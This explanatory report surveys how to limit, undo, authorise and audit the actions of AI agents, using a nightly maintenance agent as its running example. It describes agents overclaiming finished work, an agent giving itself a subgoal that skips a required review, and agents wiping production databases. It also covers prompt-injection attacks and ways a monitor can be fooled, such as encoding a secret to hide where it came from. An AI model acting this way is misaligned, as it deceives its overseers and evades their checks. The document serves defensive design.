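A key can prevent a second deployment even when the company doesn't know whether the first one happened. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, separated these two problems by crashing a program that carried out agents' actions on a simulated service. The full version of the program used keys, kept a lasting record of each action and, after a crash, queried the service to find out what had happened. It repeated none of 200 actions, while simpler versions repeated 117. When Xu removed the query, the program still repeated no actions, but in all 100 cases where the crash came just after the effect, it couldn't establish whether the action had taken place.

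*Nexus* (2026) reports a similar crash, which happened after the third of six steps had taken effect but before the agent had recorded it. Over six runs, agents without a record of finished steps repeated 18 steps. They repeated none when they had that record and the service recognised repeats. These safeguards slow the system down. Xu's full version handled about one-seventh as many actions per second as the simplest one, which would matter to a busy payment system but not to an agent with 52 actions a night.

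The agent's own account is an unreliable record of what happened. In the main LIMBO experiment, 1,279 runs produced at least one duplicate, and in 90 percent of them the agent reported the task as completed. LIMBO's report form has a field for operations whose outcome is uncertain, but the agent left it empty in 80 percent of these runs.

Some of these reports were honest mistakes. When the network delivered a request twice, the agent received a normal success message, and some late commits may have happened after the agent had finished. But after a timeout, the agent had a reason for doubt and could have mentioned it.

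Agents also overstate their work when there is no network fault. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 claims, 69.3 percent of its collection, as overstating what the agent had achieved. In one case, the agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes to a place the request was not tracking, and reported "Done". *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that training may reward the appearance of finished work without reliably checking that the work is finished, but this explanation has not been established.

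The nightly agent's emailed report could therefore read "one deployment, completed" after two deployments or none. The gateway can fill in that line from the hosting platform's list of deployments instead of the agent's summary, and write "unknown" if the platform doesn't respond. A request that arrives late could still make the line wrong, so somebody should check the report against the list at the start of the working day.

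## Which effects can be held back or undone?

An idempotency key can stop the nightly agent from deploying version 8.2 twice, but it doesn't help if version 8.2 is faulty. In that case, the company needs to have held the deployment back until someone found the fault, or to undo it afterwards. Whether it can do either depends on the kind of effect and how much time has passed.

### Five kinds of effect

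| What the company can do | How it works | The nightly agent's effects |
|---|---|---|
| Stage the effect | Apply the change to a private copy, then make it real or discard it | The postcode corrections, before they reach the live table |
| Delay it | Keep the request waiting, then send or cancel it | The deployment and the email, before the gateway sends them |
| Reverse it | Restore exactly what was there before | A correction, if the gateway saved the old postcode and nobody has edited the row since |
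| Compensate for it | Take another action that repairs most of the harm | The deployment, because the company can put version 8.1 back, although any bills that version 8.2 sent stay sent |
| None of these | Accept the result | The email, once it has gone |

An effect can move down this table within a minute. At 2 a.m. the gateway can still cancel the email, but nobody can once the mail service has sent it. In LIMBO's list of services, Li labels only one kind of write, sending mail, as irreversible.

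A policy also has to allow changes to be undone. The nightly policy allows one deployment, so the gateway would reject a second one to restore version 8.1. Even if the gateway allowed it, the hosting platform would treat the second deployment as a repeat if it carried that night's key. The owner could let the gateway restore the previous version under a separate key when the new version fails its tests. The agent would then not need permission to deploy old versions, some of which may have known security flaws.

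### How Kairos holds an effect while the agent continues

A monitor that can only allow or refuse an action has to decide as soon as the action arrives, but the evidence may come later. Hempel and colleagues give the example of an agent that follows a stranger's guide to set up a code repository. One step is to install a hook that runs before each commit. Many honest guides include the same step, and what the hook does becomes clear only when it runs. Refusing every such hook would break ordinary work, while allowing them all would let an attacker plant code.

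Their system, Kairos, can postpone the decision:

1. The agent runs in a virtual machine with three ways out: a shared working folder, the network and the user's terminal. A monitor outside the machine sees everything that crosses in either direction, whether a tool call or a script caused it.
2. The monitor compares each outgoing effect with the owner's policy and refuses anything a rule forbids. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as an address or a command, came from a trusted source and its destination may receive any sensitive data it carries. It defers the rest.
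3. A deferred file change stays in a separate layer over the real folder. The agent sees the new file, but the real folder doesn't change.
4. A deferred request that would change an outside system waits at a proxy. The agent receives a stand-in reply and carries on. A request that fetches information can't wait in this way, because the agent needs the real answer, so Kairos decides on it before sending it.
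5. Later effects may build on the held ones, so Kairos holds them as a group. It settles the group before anything based on a stand-in reply leaves the machine, and at the latest when the task ends.
6. A separate language model, the *oracle*, receives the task, the policy, the record of events and the origin of each value. It releases or refuses each deferred effect, but it can't overturn a refusal by the policy. Kairos then carries out the released effects, discards the others and notifies the agent.

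In the example, Kairos defers the hook. The agent's next commit runs the hook, which tries to send the user's private key to an outside address. The policy blocks that request, and the oracle discards the hook.

Working ahead like this is called *speculative execution*, and it can mislead the agent. Suppose Kairos held the nightly deployment and returned a stand-in reply. The agent would write "version 8.2 deployed" in its report. Kairos would have to settle the deployment before releasing the report, but it can't remove the stand-in reply from the text the model has already read. If the oracle refused the deployment, the report would be correct only if the agent acted on the notice of the refusal.

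### What Kairos guarantees, and how it performed

Kairos guarantees that every effect leaving the machine passes the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that a refused effect never becomes visible outside. These guarantees hold even if an attacker fully controls the agent, provided that the host, the virtual machine and the monitor work correctly and the machine has no other way out. Hempel and colleagues exclude escapes from the virtual machine, covert channels, outages and harm from the agent's reply to its user. They also assume that the model's provider doesn't help the attacker, since traffic to the provider isn't held.

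Kairos can still release the wrong effects. It traces a value by looking for the same text in what the agent has read, ignoring differences in capitalization and spacing, so an agent could hide where a password came from by encoding it before sending it.

The researchers tested these decisions against planted instructions on three benchmarks. Two of these are AgentDyn, which has open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo, in which the attacker rewrites each instruction over six rounds to get past the defence.

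| Benchmark and agent | Successful attacks, without and with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% | 59.8% → 69.5% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% | 55.5% → 37.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% → 8.8% | 66.7% → 65.3% | not reported |

A stricter version, which refused everything the policy didn't release, let through about as many attacks on AgentDojo but completed only 42.7 percent of ordinary tasks. So the security came from the policy, and postponing decisions allowed more ordinary tasks to be completed. Postponement helps less on long tasks: on AgentDyn, tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90 percent of their success rate, while those that continued past two or more kept 62 percent.

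Besides the small delays on each file operation and request, the oracle increased token use by 17.7 percent in ordinary runs and 33.6 percent under attack. Some of the rewritten attacks succeeded. They targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document, and the oracle mistook the document's instructions for the user's.

These benchmarks simulate their tools inside one program, so there was no machine boundary to guard. An adapter turned each tool call into an event for Kairos, and the policy specified which tools were reversible. The benchmarks therefore test Kairos's decisions, but not whether its virtual machine catches everything. Each configuration ran only once.

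### Which effects should stand or fall together?

Kairos holds back an effect when the source of a value is in doubt. Other designs address failures in later steps, and they differ in how much earlier work they undo.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pairs each action with another that undoes it. The user looks at the result, then keeps it or reverses it. For a database, GoEX can have a language model write the reverse command, or it can leave a transaction open until the user decides. Leaving the transaction open guarantees that the database can be restored to its earlier state, but other users may have to wait until the transaction closes. The reverse command lets them continue, but it may be wrong, so GoEX first tries it on a small mock database. Users can also ask for a group of actions to succeed or fail as a whole. The paper doesn't measure how often the model's reverse commands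 work.

A *saga*, a database pattern from 1987, covers a whole series of steps. Each step takes effect immediately and has a matching step that compensates for it. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, apply this to a trip with a flight to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne and a second hotel. If the fourth booking fails, the system works backwards:

*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *T*₄ fails → *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁

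Here *T* is a booking and *C* its cancellation, so the train is cancelled first, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight. This doesn't always return the traveller exactly to the start, because the airline may keep a fee. Chang and Geng tested their system on planning problems, such as rearranging a family dinner after a flight delay, so their tests are weak evidence of how well it would cancel real bookings.

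A saga cannot handle a step that nothing can cancel. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) therefore sorts effects by whether they can be reversed before carrying them out. It runs reversible effects immediately and compensates for them if the transaction fails. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the transaction *commits* (its effects become final). If a flight booking fails, Atomix cancels the hotel and discards the unsent confirmation email.

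Atomix also makes a transaction wait for earlier work on the same data. Each transaction *T* has a number *e*(*T*), and each resource *r* has a marker, its *frontier*, which moves up as earlier transactions finish. *T* may commit only when

frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* has read or may change

The nightly agent's corrections wait while another agent with a lower number is still working on the customer table. If that other agent changes a row the nightly agent has already read, Atomix aborts the corrections so that the nightly agent can try again with current data.

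Mohammadi and colleagues ran 500 trials in which a workflow prepared an email that later turned out to be one it should not send. Saga compensation still sent 400 of these emails, and a method that restores a saved state and replays the work sent 200. Atomix sent none, and it delivered all 500 emails in matching trials where the email should be sent. Two older methods also sent none of the unwanted emails once the researchers had written special code for the email tool. However, Atomix sent 300 when the researchers gave the email the wrong label, so its protection depends on someone classifying each tool correctly.

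If a transaction has two irreversible effects, such as two emails, Atomix can hold both back, but it then sends them one after the other, and the second may fail after the first has gone out. No layer above the services can prevent this, so Atomix records whether each one went out.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the agent's whole task as one transaction. It makes local changes in a private copy and holds outside requests in an *outbox*. Before committing, it checks the combined result. If the check fails, it discards the copy and cancels the requests in the outbox. In one example, an agent reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the company's chat service. Each step looks normal on its own, but Cordon's record links the message to the key, so it can stop the message before it is sent.

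Chen and colleagues built 45 risky workflows, all of which produced a forbidden effect when run without protection. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The researchers designed the workflows around risks that only appear across several steps, so the comparison favours Cordon, which examines whole tasks. In a separate rollback test, Cordon restored the files well enough for work to resume in all 15 trials, taking a median of about 4 milliseconds. A standard git reset succeeded in none because it left behind new files that git wasn't tracking.

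Treating the nightly agent's whole task as one transaction would work badly, because a failed deployment would cancel 50 good corrections and leave the operations manager without a report when it mattered most. Mohammadi and colleagues recommend the smallest unit whose effects must settle together. Each correction can be a separate unit, since a problem with one customer's edit is no reason to undo the other 49, and the deployment can be another. The email should wait until the gateway has the outcome of both jobs, but it should go out even if they failed.

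### What the owner of a service can do

A company can hold back only the requests that pass through its own controls, but the owner of a service can protect the data whichever route a request takes. Railway, for example, added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API after the deletion at PocketOS. Railway's *Changelog #0288* calls this a *soft delete*, which the user can still undo.

The delay should be longer than the longest period when nobody is watching, or the service should alert somebody when the countdown starts. If the nightly agent deleted a volume at 2 a.m. on a Saturday, a 48-hour delay would end at 2 a.m. on Monday, before anyone came back to work.

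Services can also stage changes, so that a request only prepares a deletion and a person applies it. According to daily.dev, Railway's built-in agent does this with destructive operations. In May 2026 a customer, danniel-porto, reported in *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!* that the agent had erased a database. According to Railway's automated reply, the customer's screenshots showed the removal as "Discarded", so it had never taken effect.

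Neither measure helps when an agent overwrites data without deleting anything. In *Undo Agent wiped my production database in error*, another customer, denseflux, describes asking an agent to install a program with its own database. By this account, the agent gave the program the address of the production database, and the data there was lost. The customer's plan didn't include backups, and Railway first sent an automated reply that it doesn't restore data in such cases.

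Only a separate copy that the agent's credentials can't access protects against overwriting. For the nightly agent, a different account could copy the customer table each evening, using a credential that can add copies but can't change or delete old ones. The company should also keep some copies for months. If the agent wrote wrong postcodes every night and nobody noticed, each new backup would contain the mistakes, and a system that kept only a week of copies would soon have no good ones left.

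### Can undoing replace permission?

Patil and colleagues argue that people should often judge what an agent has done instead of approving it beforehand, because results are easier to judge than code. The evidence on approval fatigue supports them. Their argument is convincing for changes to a private copy of a file or table, where a mistake wastes little more than the time needed to discard it.

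Disclosures can't be undone. If the nightly report goes to the wrong person with a customer's phone number in it, deleting the message later doesn't make that person forget the number. Patil and colleagues accept this about email, so they instead limit the possible damage in advance, for instance by letting an agent read mail but not send it. This amounts to prior permission.

Undoing an effect also comes too late when others have already acted on it. Suppose the agent puts a wrong postcode in the table at 2 a.m. and the warehouse uses it to label a parcel at 7 a.m. Once the parcel has left, restoring the old postcode at 9 a.m. doesn't bring it back. Atomix has the same problem with effects it runs immediately, because people outside the system can see them before it compensates for them.

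If an agent can destroy the means of recovery, none of its actions can be relied on to be reversible. A 48-hour window for restoring deleted items is no protection if the agent's credential also lets it empty the bin, and a saved list of old postcodes is no use if the agent can edit the list. Somebody therefore has to restrict the agent's access to the recovery copies beforehand, so relying on undo still requires at least one strict limit on what the agent may do.

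Even a perfect undo is no help until somebody notices the mistake. A missing database is obvious within minutes, but a plausible wrong postcode may go unnoticed for months. The company could reasonably let the agent make its corrections without prior approval of the list if the gateway saves the old values where the agent can't reach them and a person checks a sample each morning. The email needs its fixed recipient and its check for private details before it is sent.

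## How does a standing permission stay valid from one run to the next?

Suppose the nightly agent's owner approved its policy in March. By October the agent has relied on that approval about 200 times, and much of what the owner considered may have changed. The company may have switched to a newer model, someone may have added a database rule that emails customers whenever their address changes, and the operations manager may have moved to another job. The policy's wording hasn't changed and the credentials still work, so no check fails.

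A change can give an old permission more effects than its owner approved, as the new database rule does. Zhang and Zhang point out that a change can also alter what the task needs. If the agent once checked doubtful postcodes with an outside service and now uses a local file, it no longer needs permission to send postcodes out, but it keeps that permission until somebody removes it.

### One key for months, or new authority for each run

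The simplest way to run a nightly job is to give it a key that works until somebody cancels it. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, describes an alternative from the internet company Cloudflare. He objects that long-lived keys outlast the work they were meant for and remain in memory, logs or settings, where somebody can copy and reuse them. His design treats each scheduled run as a new task:

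1. A person approves a *template* that lists what this kind of task may do.
2. When a run starts, the system keeps only the permissions in the template that the person or system behind the run, the agent service and the owners of the data also allow. These form the run's ceiling.
3. The system issues a credential that expires by the end of the run. The credential works only with a second key, which the software around the model holds and the model never receives.
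4. That software checks each tool call against the ceiling, and network controls separately limit where the run can connect.
5. A run can lose permissions but never gain them. Reading sensitive data, for example, can remove its access to outside addresses.

Silverlock's example is a nightly agent that compares a payment processor's report with two of a company's ledgers and posts a summary to the finance team. Its credential lasts ten minutes. Because the report is sensitive, the system closes the agent's routes to the processor and its support desk before the model sees it. One ledger entry contains a planted instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. The original permission ceiling allowed support cases, but the run has lost that permission by then, so the attempt fails.

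A thief who copies such a credential has only minutes to use it, and also needs the second key. Checking permissions at the start of each run also catches some changes. If the owner of the customer table withdraws access on Tuesday afternoon, Tuesday night's run can't read the table. But a new credential can still carry an outdated permission. If nobody has reviewed the template since March, the system will grant the permissions approved in March every night.

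An agent that saves notes can also carry problems from one run to the next. An instruction planted in its notes on Monday may influence Tuesday's run, which starts with its permissions restored. Silverlock therefore proposes that the system examine saved memory before a run begins, and restrict or refuse the run if it can't classify the memory's contents. His paper reports no tests of the design, and Cloudflare sells the kind of network and security services the design would use.

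### A limit that several runs share

Giving each run its own permission can make it harder to enforce a limit on the total. Suppose the nightly agent starts at 2:00, corrects 30 rows and stalls. At 2:20 the scheduler treats it as crashed and starts another run with a new credential and a new allowance of 50 rows. If the original run then resumes, the two runs can correct 100 rows in total without either exceeding its own limit.

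Zhou and Zhang describe the same problem with delegation. A user authorises one purchase, but the agent passes the job to two purchasing agents that may each buy one item. Both obey their limits, and the user gets two items. *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that independent checks can't protect a shared budget. If the budget is 10 and nothing has been spent, two agents can each make a valid purchase of 6 and together spend 12.

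Like Macaroons, the signed tokens in *AIP* (2026), a protocol for delegation between agents, can limit what a sub-agent spends but can't keep a running total, so the software running the agents has to keep it. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 incidents of agents overrunning their budgets, offers a partial remedy. When a parent agent gives a sub-agent part of its budget, the program subtracts that part from the parent's budget, so two agents can't hold the same money.

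Agents that draw on one total need a shared record, and the order of operations matters. If two runs both read "49 rows used" and then both make a correction, the total is 51. Zhou and Zhang's remedy is to check the remaining amount and reserve part of it in one indivisible step. For the nightly agent, the company can keep the count in the same database as the customer table and make each correction in one transaction:

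```
begin
  add 1 to tonight's count       only if the count is below 50
  set row 4021 to "SW1A 1AA"     only if it still holds "SW1A1AA"
commit if both changes succeeded; otherwise undo both
```

The count is kept per night, so a restarted run continues from 30 instead of zero. If two runs attempt the fiftieth correction, only one succeeds. Retrying a correction that already succeeded changes neither the row nor the count, because the old postcode is no longer there. A delayed request can't exceed the limit, because the database checks the count when the request runs.

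The same method can control totals over longer periods. A nightly limit resets every night, so the owner might add a monthly limit of 500 rows and review the corrections if the agent reaches it.

### When a reservation should not come back

A company usually can't make an outside payment and update its own count of spending in a single transaction, so it has to reserve part of the budget, send the request and record the outcome later. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a timeout can then break the limit even when every allocation was correct.

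In one example, a user permits two paid operations, and a coordinating agent allots one each to workers A and B. B makes its payment. A sends a payment request, but the reply gets lost. The software managing A treats A as failed and returns its allowance to the coordinator, which gives it to B for a second payment. A's original payment then goes through, bringing the total to three when the user permitted two.

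The budget should therefore treat A's payment as possibly spent until the service confirms what happened. In simplified form, Zhu and Wang's accounting rule is

available + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued

After the timeout, one of the two operations in the budget is spent and the other is uncertain, so neither is available. The uncertain one becomes available again only if the service proves that the payment didn't happen and can't happen later. If nobody can ever find out, the company writes it off. This keeps spending within the limit, but the agent may run out of budget without having used it all.

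A shared record also fails if the workers lose contact with it. Zhu and Wang prove that two disconnected workers can't both keep the right to spend the same unit without risking a double spend. The coordinator has to divide the budget beforehand, for instance by giving each worker 25 rows. Each can then continue alone, but neither can use the other's leftover rows.

Zhu and Wang tested the rule with a model checker, which explores the possible orders of events in a small system, and with two database processes that they deliberately crashed. The limit held in every schedule they tried, and the tests caught a faulty version that returned allowances after a timeout. Their guarantee holds only if every payment passes through a gateway that checks the reservation.

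### Withdrawing a permission

What an owner can stop by withdrawing a permission depends on how far the action has gone.

| State of the action | What withdrawing the permission does | What else the owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent hasn't sent the request | Blocks it, if the gateway or service knows about the withdrawal | A check against the current permission when the request arrives |
| The service has accepted the request but not carried it out | Nothing by itself | Cancellation by the service, or another permission check just before it acts |
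| The effect has happened | Prevents further requests only | A way to reverse or compensate for the effect, where one exists |
| Nobody knows whether it happened | Blocks a retry but doesn't settle the original request | An answer from the service, with the action counted as possibly done until then |

Revoking an agent's credential doesn't necessarily cancel a request the agent has already submitted. The service checks the credential when the request arrives, then puts a job in its own queue. The program that later runs the job may act under the service's authority, without checking whether the agent's credential is still valid.

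Other signs that an agent has stopped are just as limited. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process exit. The task had already put a message in another system's queue, and a worker there can still act on it. They propose a procedure that also covers such leftovers:

1. Retire the current version of the permission, so that nobody can issue new authority under it.
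2. Have each service install a *fence*, a rule that refuses any effect that depends on the retired version.
3. Account for every request that a service accepted before its fence was in place, and every message still travelling between services.
4. Report that the permission has no remaining effects to come, that some remain, or that the evidence is insufficient. A timeout never counts as proof that everything has stopped.

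In simulated tests, an effect scheduled earlier still went through in two runs that only cancelled the task and in one that retired the permission without fences. With fences in place, the services rejected the effect. If a service offers no way to query, block or confirm its pending work, the result remains undecided.

The procedure withdraws one permission without shutting down everything that used it. If the company's daytime team uses the same deployment worker under a separate permission, the worker can keep running for that team after the nightly agent loses access.

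Changes between approval and action have caused faults in real products. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for faults that have since been fixed. In five, an approval remained usable after the facts behind it had changed. In the other 12, the approval didn't cover the effect that occurred, although nothing had changed in between.

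Santos-Grueiro also tested whether five models would respect the withdrawal of a permission when the prompt stated the rule. Timely notice of the change prevented nearly all unauthorised effects by the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models, and fewer by the other two. Without notice, all five usually completed the task, even when they could have found the change by reading a record. He proposes combining the final check and the effect in a single step, as EBL-Core does.

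Even a well-designed withdrawal of permission takes time to reach every system. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) recommends recording that delay, what the agent completed before the withdrawal took effect, and what could still happen. People should treat a delay longer than a stated limit as an incident. For the nightly agent, the owner could require the gateway to stop within a minute and occasionally test this with a harmless request.

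### When does a changed agent need a new permission?

An owner who withdrew permission after every change would soon be doing little else. Zhang and Zhang propose deciding in advance which kinds of change a permission may survive. They list six classes, which can overlap:

| What changes | How it could happen to the nightly agent |
|---|---|
| What controls its decisions | The company installs a new model or rewrites the instructions |
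| Its tools | `update_row` starts sending data to another service |
| Delegation | The agent starts using a sub-agent with a different model |
| The task or its stage | The agent moves from testing a release to deploying it |
| The trust placed in its information | Text from a customer's record becomes a saved rule |
| The checks around it | Somebody turns off the sandbox or the log |

The permission contains a *transition envelope*, the list of changes after which it stays valid. If any other change occurs, the monitor suspends the permission before the next protected action, even if the change doesn't let the agent cause more effects than before. For example, a new model may have the same tools as the old one, but the owner has never evaluated how it uses them.

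The permission also fixes a *ceiling*, *B*, which only the user can raise. Beneath it, the agent's current authority can rise and fall:

authority now = proposed authority ∩ *B*

Lowering an agent's authority needs no approval, but raising it needs evidence that the user specified in advance. For example, the nightly agent might start with permission to correct 10 rows a night, under a ceiling of 50, and move up after a person has checked its corrections for two weeks. Authority should also lapse when the agent stops using it. Otherwise, as evidence accumulated, the agent's authority would rise to the ceiling and stay there.

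Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects beyond the ceilings the user issued, if the monitor still meets their conditions and every sub-agent's authority stays within its parent's. A changed tool can make the monitor fail those conditions.

The evidence rule gives a weaker assurance than the ceiling. If the agent can produce the evidence itself, for instance by running tests and reporting that they passed, an attacker controlling it may be able to raise the limit to 50 rows. Starting at 10 rows would still limit the damage from honest mistakes, but the guaranteed limit against an attacker would be 50. To guarantee a lower limit, the owner must require evidence the agent can't produce, such as a signature from the person who checked the rows. For the same reason, Zhang and Zhang object to schemes that remove the last limit once an agent has performed well for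 long enough.

They have not run an experiment, but they propose replaying tasks while changing the agent in controlled ways. This would measure how often old permissions remain valid, how often actions exceed their limits, how often harmless changes suspend the work, and how often users must approve again. Nobody yet knows how those rates would compare in practice. Some changes will be hard to detect because a provider may alter its model without telling customers. Changes that are each permitted can also be dangerous in combination, as when a new software package and a later settings change together open a network connection.

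### Goals that the agent sets itself

An agent may also change its goal during a long task. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents*, give the example of an agent diagnosing a failed deployment. The agent is permitted to select an unreviewed version of a program and to direct customers' traffic to it, but it must record a review between those two steps. After selecting the version, the agent gives itself a new goal, "production responds", and plans to redirect the traffic immediately, without recording the review. A checker that looks at one action at a time would allow this, because both actions are on the agent's list of permitted actions.

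Zhu and Wang instead require permission for the new goal. The user approves a structured contract for the whole task, which states the permitted sequences of actions, the forbidden outcomes, the resources and what counts as success. When the agent proposes a *subgoal*, a smaller goal within the task, a separate checker requires

*K*(subgoal) ⊆ *K*(parent goal) ∩ *L*(*t*)

*K* is the set of action sequences that a goal could still produce. *L*(*t*) is the set of sequences that the contract still permits after the agent has taken actions *t*. In the example, *t* is "select the unreviewed version". *L*(*t*) includes recording a review and then redirecting traffic, but not redirecting traffic immediately, so the checker refuses the subgoal before any customer reaches the unreviewed version.

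The checker also prevents a subgoal from expanding the task's resources, dropping an unfinished obligation or replacing the success condition with an easier one. If the policy or a relevant fact changes, the task pauses until the checker has re-examined the current goals. The checker then checks each effect again just before it happens.

The main theorem states that an agent under this system never leaves the contract's permitted sequences or causes an outcome that the contract forbids. It rests on eight assumptions:

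- Every protected effect goes through the system.
- The effect that runs is the effect that the checker examined.
- The system's model covers the possible results of each action.
- The listed sequences for each goal include everything that the goal could lead to.
- The checker works correctly.
- Changes to policies, goals and effects happen in one agreed order.
- The task starts in a valid state.
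- One user and one contract govern the whole task.

A second theorem shows that if the agent closes all its goals properly, the user's original success condition holds. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will finish.

Zhu and Wang tested the system on 48 pairs of constructed cases, each pairing a legitimate plan with one that had drifted from the task. A list of permitted actions let 33 of the 48 drifted plans reach a forbidden state. A stronger check of the full history and all planned actions prevented every forbidden state but still let 11 drifted plans finish. Those 11 had expanded their resources, relied on outdated permission or combined goals without the required evidence. The complete system refused 43 drifted plans, paused the other five for new authorisation, and finished all 48 legitimate ones. Checking a new goal took a median of 84 microseconds.

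The researchers built the 48 pairs to test these rules, and the pairs had only 25 distinct structures, so the results are better evidence that the program follows its design than of how it would handle unfamiliar work. The method also needs a complete, finite description of the task. This is practical for the nightly agent, which has few tools and a fixed order of work, but a request such as "improve our billing system" would be much harder to express as permitted sequences.

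### How often should somebody renew the permission?

Frequent renewal would catch changes sooner, but it would also interrupt work and produce more requests for people to approve without reading. If the owner had to approve the nightly agent before every run, they would get 365 requests a year, nearly all identical. Silverlock compares this with Windows User Account Control, which asked for confirmation so often that people began to ignore it. He offers no new measurements, but the comparison fits the approval fatigue seen among users of coding agents.

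The system can handle routine renewal automatically. It can issue a new credential every night, check that the resource owners still allow the work, and compare the agent, its tools and its checks with the versions the owner approved. The comparison has to ignore harmless differences. Zhang and Zhang warn that cancelling a permission whenever any byte changes would reject many harmless changes, and an agent that saves notes would lose its permission every night.

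People should then see requests only when something important has changed. Zhou and Zhang suggest using each request to explain what extra access it would permit and whether a less intrusive alternative exists. The owner can judge a request such as "the update tool can now email customers", but could easily approve a full policy with one changed line without reading it.

Records of past runs can suggest changes to a template, but Silverlock leaves the decision to a person because the records can be misleading. A permission the agent hasn't used for months may be the one it needs to recover from a rare failure. An action the system keeps refusing may be one the agent legitimately needs, or one an attacker is repeating until it looks routine.

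Automatic checks also can't detect that the owner no longer wants the work done. The nightly report could go to the right address for a year after its recipient stopped reading it. The permission therefore needs to expire even if nothing technical changes, perhaps every three months, with a reminder to the owner some days before. At each renewal the owner would see how many rows the agent had corrected, what the gateway had refused and who still received the report. If nobody renewed the permission, the corrections and reports would stop, and anyone who still needed them would have a reason to ask why.

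## How can a boundary be tested, proved and audited?

When the nightly agent's permission comes up for renewal, its owner needs to know whether the controls still limit it as intended. Tests, proofs and audit records each provide part of the answer. Testing means attempting forbidden actions to see which succeed, which can reveal gaps but covers only the attempts somebody thought of. A proof covers every case within a mathematical description of the controls, but doesn't apply to anything the description leaves out. An audit record of what happened on real nights helps people trace faults, but it can't reveal a permission that the agent held and never used.

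### What a clean run can hide

Suppose somebody fixing a fault in the gateway removes the rule that limits who can receive the report. A month later, the company starts watching the agent and does so for 30 nights. Each night the agent corrects fewer than 50 rows, deploys the approved version and emails the report to the operations manager. Nobody finds a violation because the agent never tries to send the report to anyone else, though the gateway would have allowed it.

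As before, let *N* be the effects the task needs and *R* the effects within the agent's reach. If *O* is the set of effects observed during the trial, the 30 clean nights establish that

*O* ⊆ *N*

The company wants to know whether *R* ⊆ *N*. Since *O* is only part of *R*, the trial can show no unauthorised effects even when *R* contains an email to a stranger. Zhou and Zhang therefore recommend that evaluations examine both what agents do and which unauthorised effects remain possible.

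The simplest way to look for such effects is to test without the model. On a copy of the company's systems, a script can request a 51st row, a second deployment and a report sent to a stranger through the gateway. It can also try to reach the database directly from the agent's sandbox. After each attempt, the tester checks the service itself instead of relying on the error message.

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes a hidden permission that the researchers found in their own trials. Their agents had to take a private report, keep only its public fields, look up Alice's address and send her the result once. Planted text was meant to make them send the raw report instead. Without a guard, a Qwen model sent it in 15 of 20 runs and a Hermes model in 1 of 20. Neither model sent it when guarded by Agenra, the researchers' monitor, or by a simpler guard they wrote by hand.

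Agenra's policy still had a gap, because it required the message to be public but didn't require it to come from the report. No attack in the live trials exploited this, but when the researchers replayed captured calls, the policy allowed five that the hand-written guard refused. Adding a rule blocked all five and still allowed every legitimate order of steps.

A guard can also be impossible to assess when the model behaves well without it. Shivakumar and colleagues ran three Claude configurations on GitHub tasks with planted attacks, and no attack succeeded, with or without a guard. One configuration reached the planted text in only 12 of 18 runs. These trials give some information about the models but no evidence that the guard improved security.

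### What to measure

| Measure | How to obtain it for the nightly agent |
|---|---|
| Violations stopped | Count the scripted forbidden requests that had no effect, separately for each route |
| False denials | Count the legitimate corrections, deployments and emails that the controls refused |
| Task success | Count the nights when all three jobs finished correctly, with and without attacks |
| Delay | Time the same work with and without the checks |
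| Effects left open | List the forbidden requests that the controls would still allow, whether or not the agent has ever made them |

One of these measures can improve while another doesn't. In the Agenra trials, both models completed all their deliveries when nobody attacked them. Under attack, Qwen completed 5 of 20 and Hermes 10 of 20. The guards prevented the disclosure but didn't change those totals. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend reporting completed tasks alongside violations and refusals.

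The company should also check that its tests catch faulty policies. Shivakumar and colleagues made 67 systematic changes to policies and analysed the results with a program. Five changes allowed something forbidden, 22 broke legitimate work and two did both. Of the rest, 31 didn't alter the program's verdicts and seven produced policies it couldn't read. The nightly agent's owner could use the same method by removing the recipient limit from a test copy. If every test still passes, none of them covers that limit.

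### How Agenra's policy language works

Agenra checks calls with a core written in Lean, a programming language in which people can also write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. A simplified version of its policy language could express the rules for the nightly email like this:

```
tool send_report     effect: send a message to the given recipient
resolve manager      take the address from staff_directory
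permission           send a message to manager, once
origin report_body   the body of send_report must come from make_totals
```

The tool declaration describes what the tool does. Only the named directory can fill the placeholder `manager`, so an address in a customer's record can't replace it. The permission must appear in both the user's list and a separate list that the application sets. The origin rule requires the message to be the output of `make_totals`, a trusted program that keeps only the night's totals.

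The agent refers to stored values by identifier, and the core retrieves the actual value and its history, so the agent can't pass the raw table while claiming to pass the totals. When the agent calls `send_report`, the core checks the data's sensitivity label and origin, the recipient, and the remaining allowance. If every check succeeds, the core uses up the allowance before ordinary Python code runs the tool. A failed send still counts against the allowance, so a retry can't produce a second email.

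Policies are hard to edit when calls use up their limits, because widening one permission can block legitimate work as well as allow forbidden effects. Agenra searches permissions in order and counts each call against the first one that fits. Suppose a policy lists a permission for one email to an auditor, then a permission for one email to the manager, and somebody widens the first to cover either person. If the agent emails the manager first, that email uses up the widened permission, and the auditor's email fails. The agent can also now email the manager twice, which the original policy forbade.

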